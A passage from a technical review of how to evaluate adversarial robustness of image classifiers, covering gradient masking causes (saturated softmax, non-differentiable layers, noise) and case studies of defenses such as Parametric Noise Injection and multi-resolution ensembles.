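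The fourth version, on June 4, removed all the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%. The original paper had reported 93% under PGD, so this can't have been the code behind the published results. Carlini reversed the attack by making its step size negative, and accuracy fell to 4%. Carlini doesn't know why the gradient pointed backwards, but suggests that retraining or a change in the reconstruction model may be responsible. The designers didn't agree to check the adversarial examples Carlini sent them.

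### Zero gradients from a saturated softmax

A network can be so confident that its gradient disappears in the computer's arithmetic. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the true class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class i is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. When the network gives the true class a probability of almost 1, all of these derivatives are almost zero.

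This stalled the unbounded attacks on Mahmood and colleagues' undefended ballot classifiers. The attacker they consider is a company that prints ballots and wants an empty bubble to count as a vote. To trace the zero gradients, the researchers worked through the last layer by hand for two similar images of partly filled bubbles.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (mark, blank) | 49.218, −48.582 | 18.516, −18.059 |
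| Gap between the logits | 97.8 | 36.6 |
| Exact probability of "blank" | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Gradient in the experiment | zero | not zero |

Both images are marks, so the derivatives are p(mark) − 1 and p(blank). A 32-bit number has about seven significant digits, so for image A the computer rounds p(mark) to exactly 1 and the first derivative is 0. The second derivative should be 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³. The smallest 32-bit number with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers, down to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, are stored with less precision, but some hardware and software settings replace them with zero. Mahmood and colleagues give the probability as 0, which is correct only under such a setting. Even without it, multiplying the derivative by the network's weights on the way back to the pixels can easily make it zero. Once the gap between the logits exceeds about 104, the second derivative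 is zero under any setting.

For image B, p(blank) is also tiny, but the computer can store it. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient of 10⁻¹⁶ works as well as a gradient of 1.

The researchers then counted zero gradients on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. ResNet-20, a convolutional network trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, had a zero gradient at the first PGD step on all 1,000. SimpleCNN, a smaller network also trained on ambiguous marks, had a zero gradient on 498 of the marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. A linear classifier had no zero gradients.

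They fixed the attack by changing its loss. AutoAttack includes a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_true − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_other is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. A ballot classifier has only two classes, so there is no z₃, and Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator. The derivatives with respect to the two logits are then −1 and +1, however confident the network is.

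With two classes, this change affects only the arithmetic. Cross-entropy equals ln(1 + e^(z_other − z_true)), so its gradient is the gradient of z_other − z_true multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. That probability is positive, so in exact arithmetic the gradients of the two losses would have the same sign at each pixel. The next table shows accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. All the classifiers in the table except the first network had ambiguous marks in their training data.

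| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear bubbles only | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | cross-entropy | 100% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | logit difference | 100% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
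| VGG-16 | cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | logit difference | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear classifier | cross-entropy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| | logit difference | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

With the logit difference, accuracy reaches 0% at the full budget for every network. The linear classifier has no zero gradients, and its results are the same under both losses, as expected from the algebra. SimpleCNN's plateau at 50% fits the gradient counts, since the attack could fool it on blank bubbles but had no gradient on nearly all the marked ones. An evaluator can check for this pattern by splitting the attack's failures by class.

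The distortion at small budgets varies a lot between models. With cross-entropy, the second ResNet-20's measured accuracy at 16/255 was 64.7%, when its true accuracy was 0%. VGG-16 also failed the test, but its measured and true accuracies at that budget differ by only 0.3 percentage points.

FGSM with cross-entropy reduced the first ResNet-20's accuracy to 0% at the full budget, which doesn't fit this explanation, because a zero gradient should have left every image unchanged. Mahmood and colleagues don't explain the result. The FGSM run may have used a different starting point or slightly different arithmetic.

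### Other ways to recover a saturated gradient

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) had already linked failed attacks to losses below 10⁻⁸ and large gaps between logits. It fixes this by dividing the logits by a constant T greater than 1 before the softmax. With T = 10, the gap for image A shrinks from 97.8 to 9.78 and the probability of "blank" becomes about 0.00006, which is large enough to store. Dividing by T doesn't change which class has the highest score.

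Another quick check is to compute the attack in 64-bit arithmetic. That format can represent numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so a gap of 97.8 would not cause underflow. Mahmood and colleagues didn't try this. They warn that random starts are not a reliable fix, because the gradient can become zero again after the first step.

Saturation also partly explains why defensive distillation appeared robust. Pintor and colleagues found that its accuracy was 95% under the original attack but 1% when the attack used the logits instead of the softmax output. Saturation can also occur deeper inside a network. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, examined a network whose internal units operate near their limits and found that the gradient was entirely zero on 97.9% of images. When they scaled down the activations while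 computing the gradient, FGSM worked again.

A chain of unstable operations can also corrupt the gradient. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined a defense with nearly 40% reported accuracy at ε = 0.5. This remaining accuracy was evidence of gradient masking, though the defense's designers had taken the steep fall in accuracy up to that point as evidence against it. The code took a logarithm, applied a softmax and then took another logarithm for the loss, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues suspected that this sequence was corrupting the gradient.

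Nonzero gradients can also be inaccurate. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) attributes these errors to underflow and rounding, and proposes a rescaled loss to reduce them. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacks with this loss were stronger than those with cross-entropy or DLR.

No single loss is best against every defense. Against a detector that Pintor and colleagues tested, APGD with DLR left 20% accuracy, while cross-entropy left 2%. The detector gave almost equal scores to all classes on unfamiliar images, so the denominator of DLR was close to zero. It's therefore worth running attacks with both losses and counting an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

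### Non-differentiable parts and randomness

If the gradient is still zero with a loss based on logits, some component of the defense is probably flat or has no derivative. An evaluator can find that component by printing the gradient at each layer, starting from the output, and noting where it first becomes zero. BPDA can then replace the component on the backward pass.

Sometimes a defense's designers leave a non-differentiable component out of the attack. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defense that compresses images with JPEG before classification. Its designers had attacked the network without the compression and then tested the resulting images on the full defense, which kept 74% accuracy. For most test images, the attack fooled the network alone but not the full defense, which is a sign of this problem. When Pintor and colleagues used BPDA for the non-differentiable layers and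 an attack that aimed for confident mistakes, accuracy fell to about 1%.

The evaluator can easily detect randomness by computing the gradient twice for the same image. If the two gradients differ, EOT is the natural remedy.

A deterministic defense can cause the same difficulty if its loss jumps up and down between neighboring images. Pintor and colleagues measure this by sampling 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from an image and flagging it if the loss changes by at least 10% on average. k-Winners-Take-All failed this check. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change in the input can switch many units on or off. Its accuracy was 67% under the original attack. Pintor and colleagues lowered this to 9% by averaging the loss over 2,000 random points near the image, taking more steps and keeping the best result of each run. Even then, the unbounded attack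 failed on two of ten images, so the true accuracy is probably below 9%.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

When the gradient is stable and nonzero but the attack still fails, the evaluator can compare it with direct measurements of the loss. For a direction v and a small distance η, a correct gradient satisfies

v · ∇L(x) ≈ [ L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ] / 2η

*DRIFT* (2025), a paper on a defense that applies random filters, made this comparison for ten random directions per image, with η between 0.0001 and 0.01. The two sides differed by only about 0.001 to 0.01, while the median gradient length was 1.67. *DRIFT* concludes that the defense doesn't mask its gradients.

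That conclusion is too strong, because the check covers only a tiny neighborhood of each image. Moving a 224 × 224 color image by 0.01 in a random direction changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00003, roughly a thousandth of 8/255. The rounding classifier from the first section would pass such a check. At x = 0.47, its gradient and the measured slope for η = 0.01 are both zero, but for η = 0.05 the measurement crosses a jump and gives a slope of about 15.5. SABRE's second version would also pass at small η, because its rounding function does slope downwards between jumps. The comparison should therefore include distances close to the attack's step size and budget.

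It also helps to follow the gradient and plot the loss along the way, as Gomes did for several networks. If the loss falls from the start, the evaluator can try a negative step size, as Carlini did, and then look for the component that reverses the sign. If the loss rises briefly and then falls, the surface may be sharply curved near the image, as Tramèr and colleagues found after single-step adversarial training. In that case, smaller steps, more steps and random starts can help, as can adversarial examples from another network, which don't depend on the misleading gradient.

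An attack can also follow a correct gradient into a flat region or a poor local optimum. Pintor and colleagues ran unbounded APGD on ten images for each of six published robust models. With cross-entropy loss, the attack failed on two to four images for five of the models and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable and recommend attacks with a different loss. Ten images per model are too few to estimate how much the accuracy at 8/255 is overstated.

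### A network that is robust in one norm and masked in another

Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained an MNIST network that withstands ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3, the budget they used in training. They also tested it with ℓ2 PGD and reported good accuracy even at ε = 4.5. The ℓ∞ result has held up much better than the ℓ2 one.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the published network under ℓ2 with ε = 1.5. Its accuracy was 88% under an iterative gradient attack and 37% under the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original using only the model's labels. The median distance to an adversarial example was 4.8 for the gradient attack and 1.4 for the Boundary Attack, not much more than the 1.1 they found for an undefended network.

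In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network the same way and found the same gap. At an ℓ2 budget of 2, PGD left the network with 78.1% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack left it with 14.0%. All their ℓ2 attacks combined left it with 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network.

They traced the gap to the first layer, where Mądry and colleagues had already noticed that only three of the 32 filters do much. Each of the three acts as a threshold on single pixels:

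output = max(0, a · (x − 0.3))

with a positive constant a, or the same with 0.7 in place of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black background with a value of 0. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.3 can't raise them past the first threshold, so these filters stay off and the loss is smooth within the budget. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, an attack can raise 16 background pixels from 0 to 0.5, which switches on the filters at those pixels. But the slope of each filter is zero below 0.3, so the gradient gives almost no information about which 16 pixels to choose.

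Counting zero gradients could miss this fault, because the digit's own pixels still contribute to the gradient. The ℓ∞ version of the large-perturbation test doesn't reveal it either, because accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD drops sharply soon after ε = 0.3, as it should. An evaluator therefore has to test each norm in the claim separately, and add a gradient-free attack where thresholds are likely. Inspecting the filters can't replace these tests, because *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found no consistent relation between the number of such filters and gradient masking.

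### From symptom to next step

The table lists the causes in roughly the order to check them. A defense can have several at once, as the k-Winners-Take-All case shows, so the evaluator should repeat the large-perturbation test after each repair. Once the test passes, the evaluator should rerun the attack at the claimed ε.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Images stop well inside the budget, or more steps break more of them | Too little reach or too few steps | Use the gradient's sign, scale α with ε and double K |
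| The label is wrong during the run but right at the end | The attack returns its last image | Check the label at every step |
| The attack works until the evaluator adds a wrapper | A bug or an unnecessary BPDA wrapper | Remove the wrapper and use the defense's own gradient |
| The gradient is zero and the probabilities are exactly 1 and 0 | Saturated softmax | Use a logit-difference loss, divide the logits by T or switch to 64-bit arithmetic |
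| The gradient is zero even with a loss on the logits | A flat or non-differentiable component, or saturation inside the network | Find the layer where the gradient vanishes, then use BPDA or scale down the activations |
| Images fool the simplified model but not the full defense | The attack leaves out part of the defense | Run the full defense on the forward pass |
| Two gradients for the same image differ | Randomness | Use EOT and double the number of draws |
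| The loss of a deterministic defense jumps between neighboring images | An uneven loss surface | Average over nearby points and take more steps |
| Accuracy rises under attack, or a negative step size works better | A reversed gradient | Find the component with the wrong slope and replace its derivative |
| The loss rises briefly along the gradient and then falls | Sharp curvature near the image | Take smaller steps, add random starts and try examples from another network |
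| A gradient-free attack does far better than PGD in one norm | Thresholds or flat regions | Report the gradient-free result and test every norm separately |
| None of these | A poor local optimum or an unknown fault | Try other losses and starting points, and withhold the robustness claim |

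## Why passing the test does not clear a defense

An attack passes the large-perturbation test if it reduces accuracy to 0% when it may use any valid image. A robustness claim concerns a much smaller set, such as the images within 8/255 of the original. An attack can therefore pass the test and still miss adversarial examples close to the original image.

Measured accuracy equals true robust accuracy at ε = 0, because the attack can't change the input. If the attack passes the test, both are zero at ε = 1. But at 8/255, measured accuracy can still be far higher than true robust accuracy.

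### How an attack can work far away and fail nearby

The gradient at an image may point away from the nearest adversarial example. For example, a classifier might correctly label a gray value of x = 0.50 "dark" but wrongly label values between 0.47 and 0.48, and all values above 0.80, "bright". If the loss rises steadily as x increases from 0.50, PGD with a budget of 8/255 increases x and stops at 0.531, where the label is still "dark". It misses the adversarial example at 0.475, which is only 0.025 away. At ε = 1, the same attack keeps increasing x, passes 0.80 and succeeds. The attack therefore passes the test even though it failed to find an adversarial example that exists within 8/255.

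The gradient can also be more useful a short distance from the image than at the image itself. Tramèr and colleagues exploited this with an attack that takes a small random step to leave the sharply curved region around the image, then a single gradient step. Networks trained on single-step attacks remained vulnerable to this attack.

A large budget changes where the attack computes its gradients. If 100 steps can cover a total distance of 2.5ε, each step at ε = 1 moves a pixel by 0.025, or about 6.4/255. Two steps in the same direction take the pixel outside a budget of 8/255. The attack therefore computes its first two gradients within the claimed budget and most of the other 98 outside it. Almost any nonzero gradient is enough to get PGD started.

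Noise in the gradient, by contrast, wastes part of the budget at every distance. Suppose a randomized defense gives a pixel's gradient the wrong sign 40% of the time. On average, each step then moves the pixel 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its length in the right direction, so steps totaling 2.5ε move it only about 0.5ε. At ε = 8/255 that leaves half the budget unused, but at ε = 1 a shift of about 0.5 per pixel is still enough to change the label of almost any image.

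In effect, this attack measures robustness at half the stated budget. Against the defense by Zhou and colleagues, the measured accuracy at 16/255 would be about 45% instead of 27%, and the accuracy curve would still fall smoothly to zero.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, proposed adding random noise inside a network and letting training decide how much. Each weight vᵢ becomes

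ṽᵢ = vᵢ + sᵢ · η

where η is Gaussian noise with the same spread as the weights in that layer, and sᵢ is a learned strength. In ordinary training, the strengths shrink almost to zero. Adversarial training keeps some of them large, because the noise helps against the attacks used in training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small network with noisy weights had 45.9% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training alone.

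The three researchers checked their defense against all five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed. Besides the two that concern the budget, these are:

- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss

They reported that the defense showed none of the five signs of obfuscated gradients. PGD was stronger than FGSM, adversarial examples transferred from another network were weaker than direct attacks, and accuracy fell to 0% as ε rose to 1. They reported no experiment for random sampling and argued instead that PGD could break the network at larger budgets.

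One of Rakin and colleagues' results should have made them more suspicious. When they switched the noise off at test time, accuracy under PGD fell to 31.5%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The trained weights had therefore become less robust, and the measured gain depended on noise during the attack. They considered whether this meant the gradients were obfuscated and decided they weren't, partly because of the checklist.

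They also argued that more PGD steps would eventually break the network if random gradients were protecting it. Its accuracy leveled off at about 40 steps and stayed above that of adversarial training up to 100 steps. But more steps don't make any single gradient more accurate. An attack that moves in the wrong direction 40% of the time at step 10 may still do so at step 100, so accuracy can level off well above its worst-case value.

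Popovic and colleagues tested the defense with EOT. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes, and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on all 1,000. They used adversarial training for both models, with and without the noise. The attack was PGD with ten steps and five restarts, and EOT averaged over 25 noise draws per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table shows accuracy for the version with one noise strength per layer.

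| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

At a budget of 4/255, the noise seemed to add almost ten percentage points to ResNet-50's robust accuracy. But when the attack used EOT, the noisy network did more than six points worse than the one without noise. The same reversal occurred in all 16 combinations of network, budget and type of noise tested.

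The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues took the passed checklist from the original CIFAR-10 experiments and did not report an unbounded attack on their own ImageNet networks. The attack on the noisy ResNet-50 also used 25 times as many gradient computations as the attack on the noise-free one, so the table may overstate the harm from the noise, though neither point re-establishes the ten-point gain.

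### Ensemble everything everywhere

The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) passed the test more strikingly, with adversarial perturbations that looked meaningful to people. Its classifier receives four versions of each image at once, from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, with random noise and small shifts. It also makes a prediction from each of many layers inside the network, because an attack that fools the last layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected.

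A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions in a way that prevents one overconfident predictor from deciding the outcome. It subtracts each predictor's highest score from all of that predictor's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across predictors. Each class's final score is the median of its remaining scores, or the third-highest when the predictors are layers of the same network.

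The best version without adversarial training combined three such networks. Against perturbations of up to 8/255, it had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, so sampling error alone is about eight points either way.

The CIFAR-100 results also suggest that the randomness made the attack less effective. The paper lists 48.2% as the overall accuracy under attack but only 37.3% for the second of the two attacks in the suite. Many images probably fooled the network on one random draw but failed on the next, when the researchers fed them back in, because the attack had overfitted to particular draws.

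Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is robust if the attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. As evidence, they showed that images changed to fool their classifier gained visible features of the target class, and that the same process could generate pictures from scratch. They also experimented with variants of CrossMax and concluded that CrossMax was very likely not masking gradients.

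Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found severe masking at small budgets. Unbounded attacks produced images recognizable as the target class, so the gradient was useful over long distances. Close to an image, however, the loss surface was full of spikes and looked smoother only at a larger scale. One of their techniques therefore started APGD with a budget of 3ε and then shrank it to ε. In the February 2025 revision, their attacks reduced accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The binarization test, which plants adversarial examples at a known distance, also flagged the defense.

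The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero because of a bug. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the bug to how the attack measured its changes to the image. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept its change within 8/255 of the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could grow to 160/255 after 20. The attackers quickly acknowledged the mistake.

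No deterministic classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 1% on CIFAR-100 at 160/255, by the gray-image argument. The faulty attack in the first version was in effect an accidental large-perturbation test, so the defense's collapse under it was weak evidence about its robustness at 8/255. The case against the robustness claim depends on the corrected figures.

Fort maintains that the defense has some real robustness. In preliminary tests on CIFAR-100, he measured accuracy above 20% for a stronger version than the one the attackers had used. This doesn't conflict with the 14% figure, because the models differ and both numbers are upper bounds. Fort also showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the classifier with perturbations within 8/255, and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the classifier's wrong answers, for example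 seeing a house as a road. Some successful attacks may change what people see, but two images are too few to tell how common this is.

### How often the test finds masking

Gomes ran 25 steps of unbounded PGD on each of 25 CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy fell to 0% on 24 of them and to 4% on the other, Adversarial Interpolation, which is a form of adversarial training. These results give a rough idea of how often the test finds a problem.

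Gomes identified six models as masking their gradients, mostly because their accuracy was much higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. The table compares them with a network trained with ordinary PGD.

| Model | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Unbounded PGD | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training at 8/255, unstable run | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
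| Step-ll training at 16/255 | 57.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Gradient Clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| PGD training at 8/255, for comparison | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 27.5% |

The large-perturbation test made only one detection in six, but three of the passes are correct. The test evaluates a particular attack, here PGD, and PGD worked on the networks trained with FGSM and Step-ll (a single-step attack toward the class the network considers least likely). These networks mask their gradients only from single-step attacks. At 8/255, PGD already reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 3%, within 1.5 points of AutoAttack.

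The test did miss Gradient Clipping and Feature Scatter. Gradient Clipping, which limits the size of the weight updates during training, had 11.5% accuracy under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. Feature Scatter, another form of adversarial training, had 67.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack. The test therefore detected one of the three models whose accuracy PGD overstated by more than ten points.

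Even that detection depended on only a few images. The results are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of 200, so Adversarial Interpolation failed the test because about eight images were still classified correctly. An evaluator who doubled the number of attack steps, as one should when only a few images survive, might have seen it pass. On training images, Gomes found 1.5% accuracy for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.5% for Feature Scatter, which would be a single image.

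Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation stood out much more clearly in the middle of the accuracy curve than at its end. When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, their PGD accuracy fell by only 6 and 3.5 points, respectively, while accuracy for the other nine published defenses in the study fell by 26 to 34 points. This comparison would also miss Gradient Clipping, because its fall from 11.5% to 4% looks normal.

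A plot of accuracy against perturbation budget can also be mistaken for evidence of robustness. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) introduced Feature Scatter and plotted its accuracy under 20-step PGD at several budgets. The paper reported a large advantage over the network of Mądry and colleagues at every budget. Given the later AutoAttack results, some of that advantage came from PGD working less well on the Feature Scatter network.

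A model without masked gradients can also pass the test with an inflated score. For the other 19 models, PGD accuracy at 8/255 was up to eight points higher than AutoAttack accuracy.

### Two parts of the loss that pull in different directions

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, explain why PGD works poorly against Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. An attack can succeed by raising the score of a wrong class or by lowering the score of the true class. The logit-difference loss used on the ballot classifiers, z_other − z_true, combines the two, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of z_other and −z_true. When these have opposite signs at a pixel, the larger one determines which way the pixel moves. On these defenses, the term that lowers the true class's score dominates and leads the attack into a flat region. Cross-entropy has the same weakness.

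In the paper's one-dimensional example, an input at 0 has a perturbation budget of 2. The combined gradient sends the attack to +2, where the classifier is still correct, but an attack that only raised the wrong class's score would move toward −2 and succeed. The researchers saw the same effect on real defenses, where PGD worked better with the true class's score left out of the loss than with the full loss.

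Their own attack uses one term at a time for its first 20 steps and both terms for the next 80. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, it reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy from 69.35% under PGD to 42.16%, and Adversarial Interpolation's from 73.05% to 45.07%. AutoAttack reduced them further, to 36.65% and 36.46%. Both defenses seem somewhat robust, but only about half as much as PGD suggests.

Both defenses use label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class. When Ma and colleagues added it alone to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own attack barely changed, from 44.70% to 44.54%. A network trained with label smoothing and no adversarial training had 10.86% accuracy under PGD and 0% under their attack. Label smoothing can therefore raise measured accuracy by several points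 without making a network more robust.

They write that the usual checks for obfuscated gradients can't detect this problem. Gomes's unbounded attack on Adversarial Interpolation is a weak exception. Neither BPDA nor EOT would help, because the loss in these models is differentiable and deterministic.

### Does failure at a high budget make robustness at a low one credible?

Räber and colleagues argue in *Keep It Real* that changing ε changes only the size of the area an attack can search and has no effect on gradient masking. They conclude that if a defense fails at a high budget, its robustness at a small one is more likely to be genuine. Addepalli and colleagues went further and treated a drop to zero accuracy at large budgets as a sign that gradient masking was absent, though they also checked that black-box attacks were weaker than AutoAttack.

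The compression defenses in *Keep It Real* are a good test of this reasoning. One of them, CRDR, has a realism setting that controls how much plausible detail it generates to replace what compression removed. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 with each defense on 5,000 ImageNet images under 400-step PGD.

| Defense | No attack | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 79.20% | 78.92% | 77.84% |
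| Hyperprior, attack uses random gradients | 79.20% | 79.22% | 76.58% |
| JPEG | 71.02% | 0.26% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.14% | 7.68% | 0.26% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.02% | 19.22% | 1.30% |

Hyperprior's resistance at 16/255 was suspicious but not conclusive, because an attack isn't guaranteed to succeed at that budget. The researchers then replaced the gradient with random numbers, and the attack did about as well. Finally, they trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used the second network's gradients in a BPDA attack, which reduced accuracy at 4/255 to 0.98%. In this case, the attack's failure at a high budget was a correct sign that the gradient was useless everywhere.

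The inference is much weaker for CRDR with high realism. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy fell as expected with the larger perturbation, from 36.10% at 4/255 to 13.86% at 16/255. But 400 steps reduced accuracy at 4/255 to 19.22%, so almost half the apparent robustness there had come from taking too few steps. More steps would probably not reduce accuracy much further, since it was already 20.84% after 100 steps and 19.94% after 200.

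A different kind of attack might still do better. The researchers ran most of their adaptive attacks, including BPDA, with ten steps. They also measured the unevenness of the loss surface, which had a standard deviation of 0.32 for CRDR with high realism and 0.05 for the classifier alone, so some masking probably remains. The low-realism version had a similar standard deviation, 0.33, but kept only 17% of its correct answers at 4/255, compared with 31% for high realism. Realism therefore does seem to make the attack harder, but the 19.22% is still an upper bound.

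Masking can change with the perturbation budget, contrary to the test's premise. The ensemble defense's loss surface was spiky near each image and smoother farther out. Räber and colleagues report the opposite change in their own results. At 16/255, BPDA sometimes did better than the true gradient, and they suggest that masking had increased because the images no longer looked natural.

What remains of the inference is the phrase "more likely". A successful attack at a high budget rules out a gradient that is zero or random everywhere. Gomes's results allow a rough estimate of how much that is worth. All 22 models whose PGD accuracy was within ten points of AutoAttack passed the unbounded test, and so did two of the three whose accuracy was further off. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the PGD figure is roughly right by

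(22/22) ÷ (2/3) = 1.5

An evaluator who sees a 50% chance that a model's robustness is not inflated should raise it to 60% after the model passes. Three inflated models are far too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that a pass is only weak evidence. A failure is strong evidence of inflation, because none of the 22 other models failed.

### Test result against true robustness

Failing the test does not prove that a defense has no robustness, either. APGD with cross-entropy failed the test on both of Mahmood and colleagues' ResNet-20 ballot networks. At 16/255, the network trained only on clear bubbles was nearly as robust as it had appeared under that attack, while the one trained with ambiguous marks had no robustness.

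The size of the shortfall also doesn't indicate the true figure. MIM, an iterative attack with momentum, left the second network with 16% accuracy at the full budget, about a quarter of what APGD left.

In the table, a claim counts as real if the best known attack leaves accuracy close to the claimed figure.

| | Claimed robustness is real | Claimed robustness is false or much too high |
|---|---|---|
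| **Attack passes the test** | Adversarial training with PGD | Parametric Noise Injection, ensemble everything everywhere, Feature Scatter, Gradient Clipping |
| **Attack fails the test** | Ballot ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, at 16/255 | SABRE, Adversarial Interpolation, ballot ResNet-20 trained with ambiguous marks |

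## Other checks that reveal a weak attack

Unlike the large-perturbation test, several other checks work at the claimed perturbation budget. Three look for the remaining warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, and random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

In each case, the attack that did worse could have done everything the better one did. An iterative attack can take one full-sized step and stop, and a white-box attacker can ignore the gradient and query the model or sample at random. An iterative or white-box attack that still does worse has missed adversarial examples that exist.

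Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image and counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose PGD breaks 600 of 1,000 images and a black-box attack breaks 400, including 100 that PGD missed. Robust accuracy is then at most 30%, not 40%. The totals don't reveal this problem, because PGD is expected to break more images than a black-box attack. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort.

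### One step, twice the steps and one random draw

Comparing PGD with FGSM takes one extra gradient per image. If FGSM breaks more images, PGD has probably become stuck in a poor local optimum. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, FGSM fooled one of the ballot networks on every image at the full budget, while APGD fooled it on none. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image and trying a smaller step size if the loss often moves the wrong way.

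Comparing PGD with FGSM misses any fault that weakens both attacks. Noise in the gradient weakens both, so PGD can still outperform FGSM while both overstate robustness, as happened with Parametric Noise Injection.

Doubling the number of iterations detects an attack that stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million steps. They point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a short attack is hard to justify. If doubling changes nothing, the attack may still have failed for another reason, such as a zero gradient.

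For a randomized defense, fixing the randomness to one draw shows whether the attack has a problem other than the noise. This takes less computation than the full attack because it doesn't require averaging over draws. However, success on a fixed draw is only weak evidence that the attack would break the complete defense, because the attack may have overfitted to that draw.

A similar check applies to defenses with an adjustable strength. The attack should succeed when the evaluator turns the strength down, and if it doesn't, something other than the defense is stopping it.

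### Plotting the loss

Plotting the loss along the gradient can reveal a reversed gradient or sharp curvature, and it needs only a few dozen evaluations of the model. For a two-dimensional plot, Pintor and colleagues run one axis through the attack's starting and final images so that the plot covers the region the attack searched.

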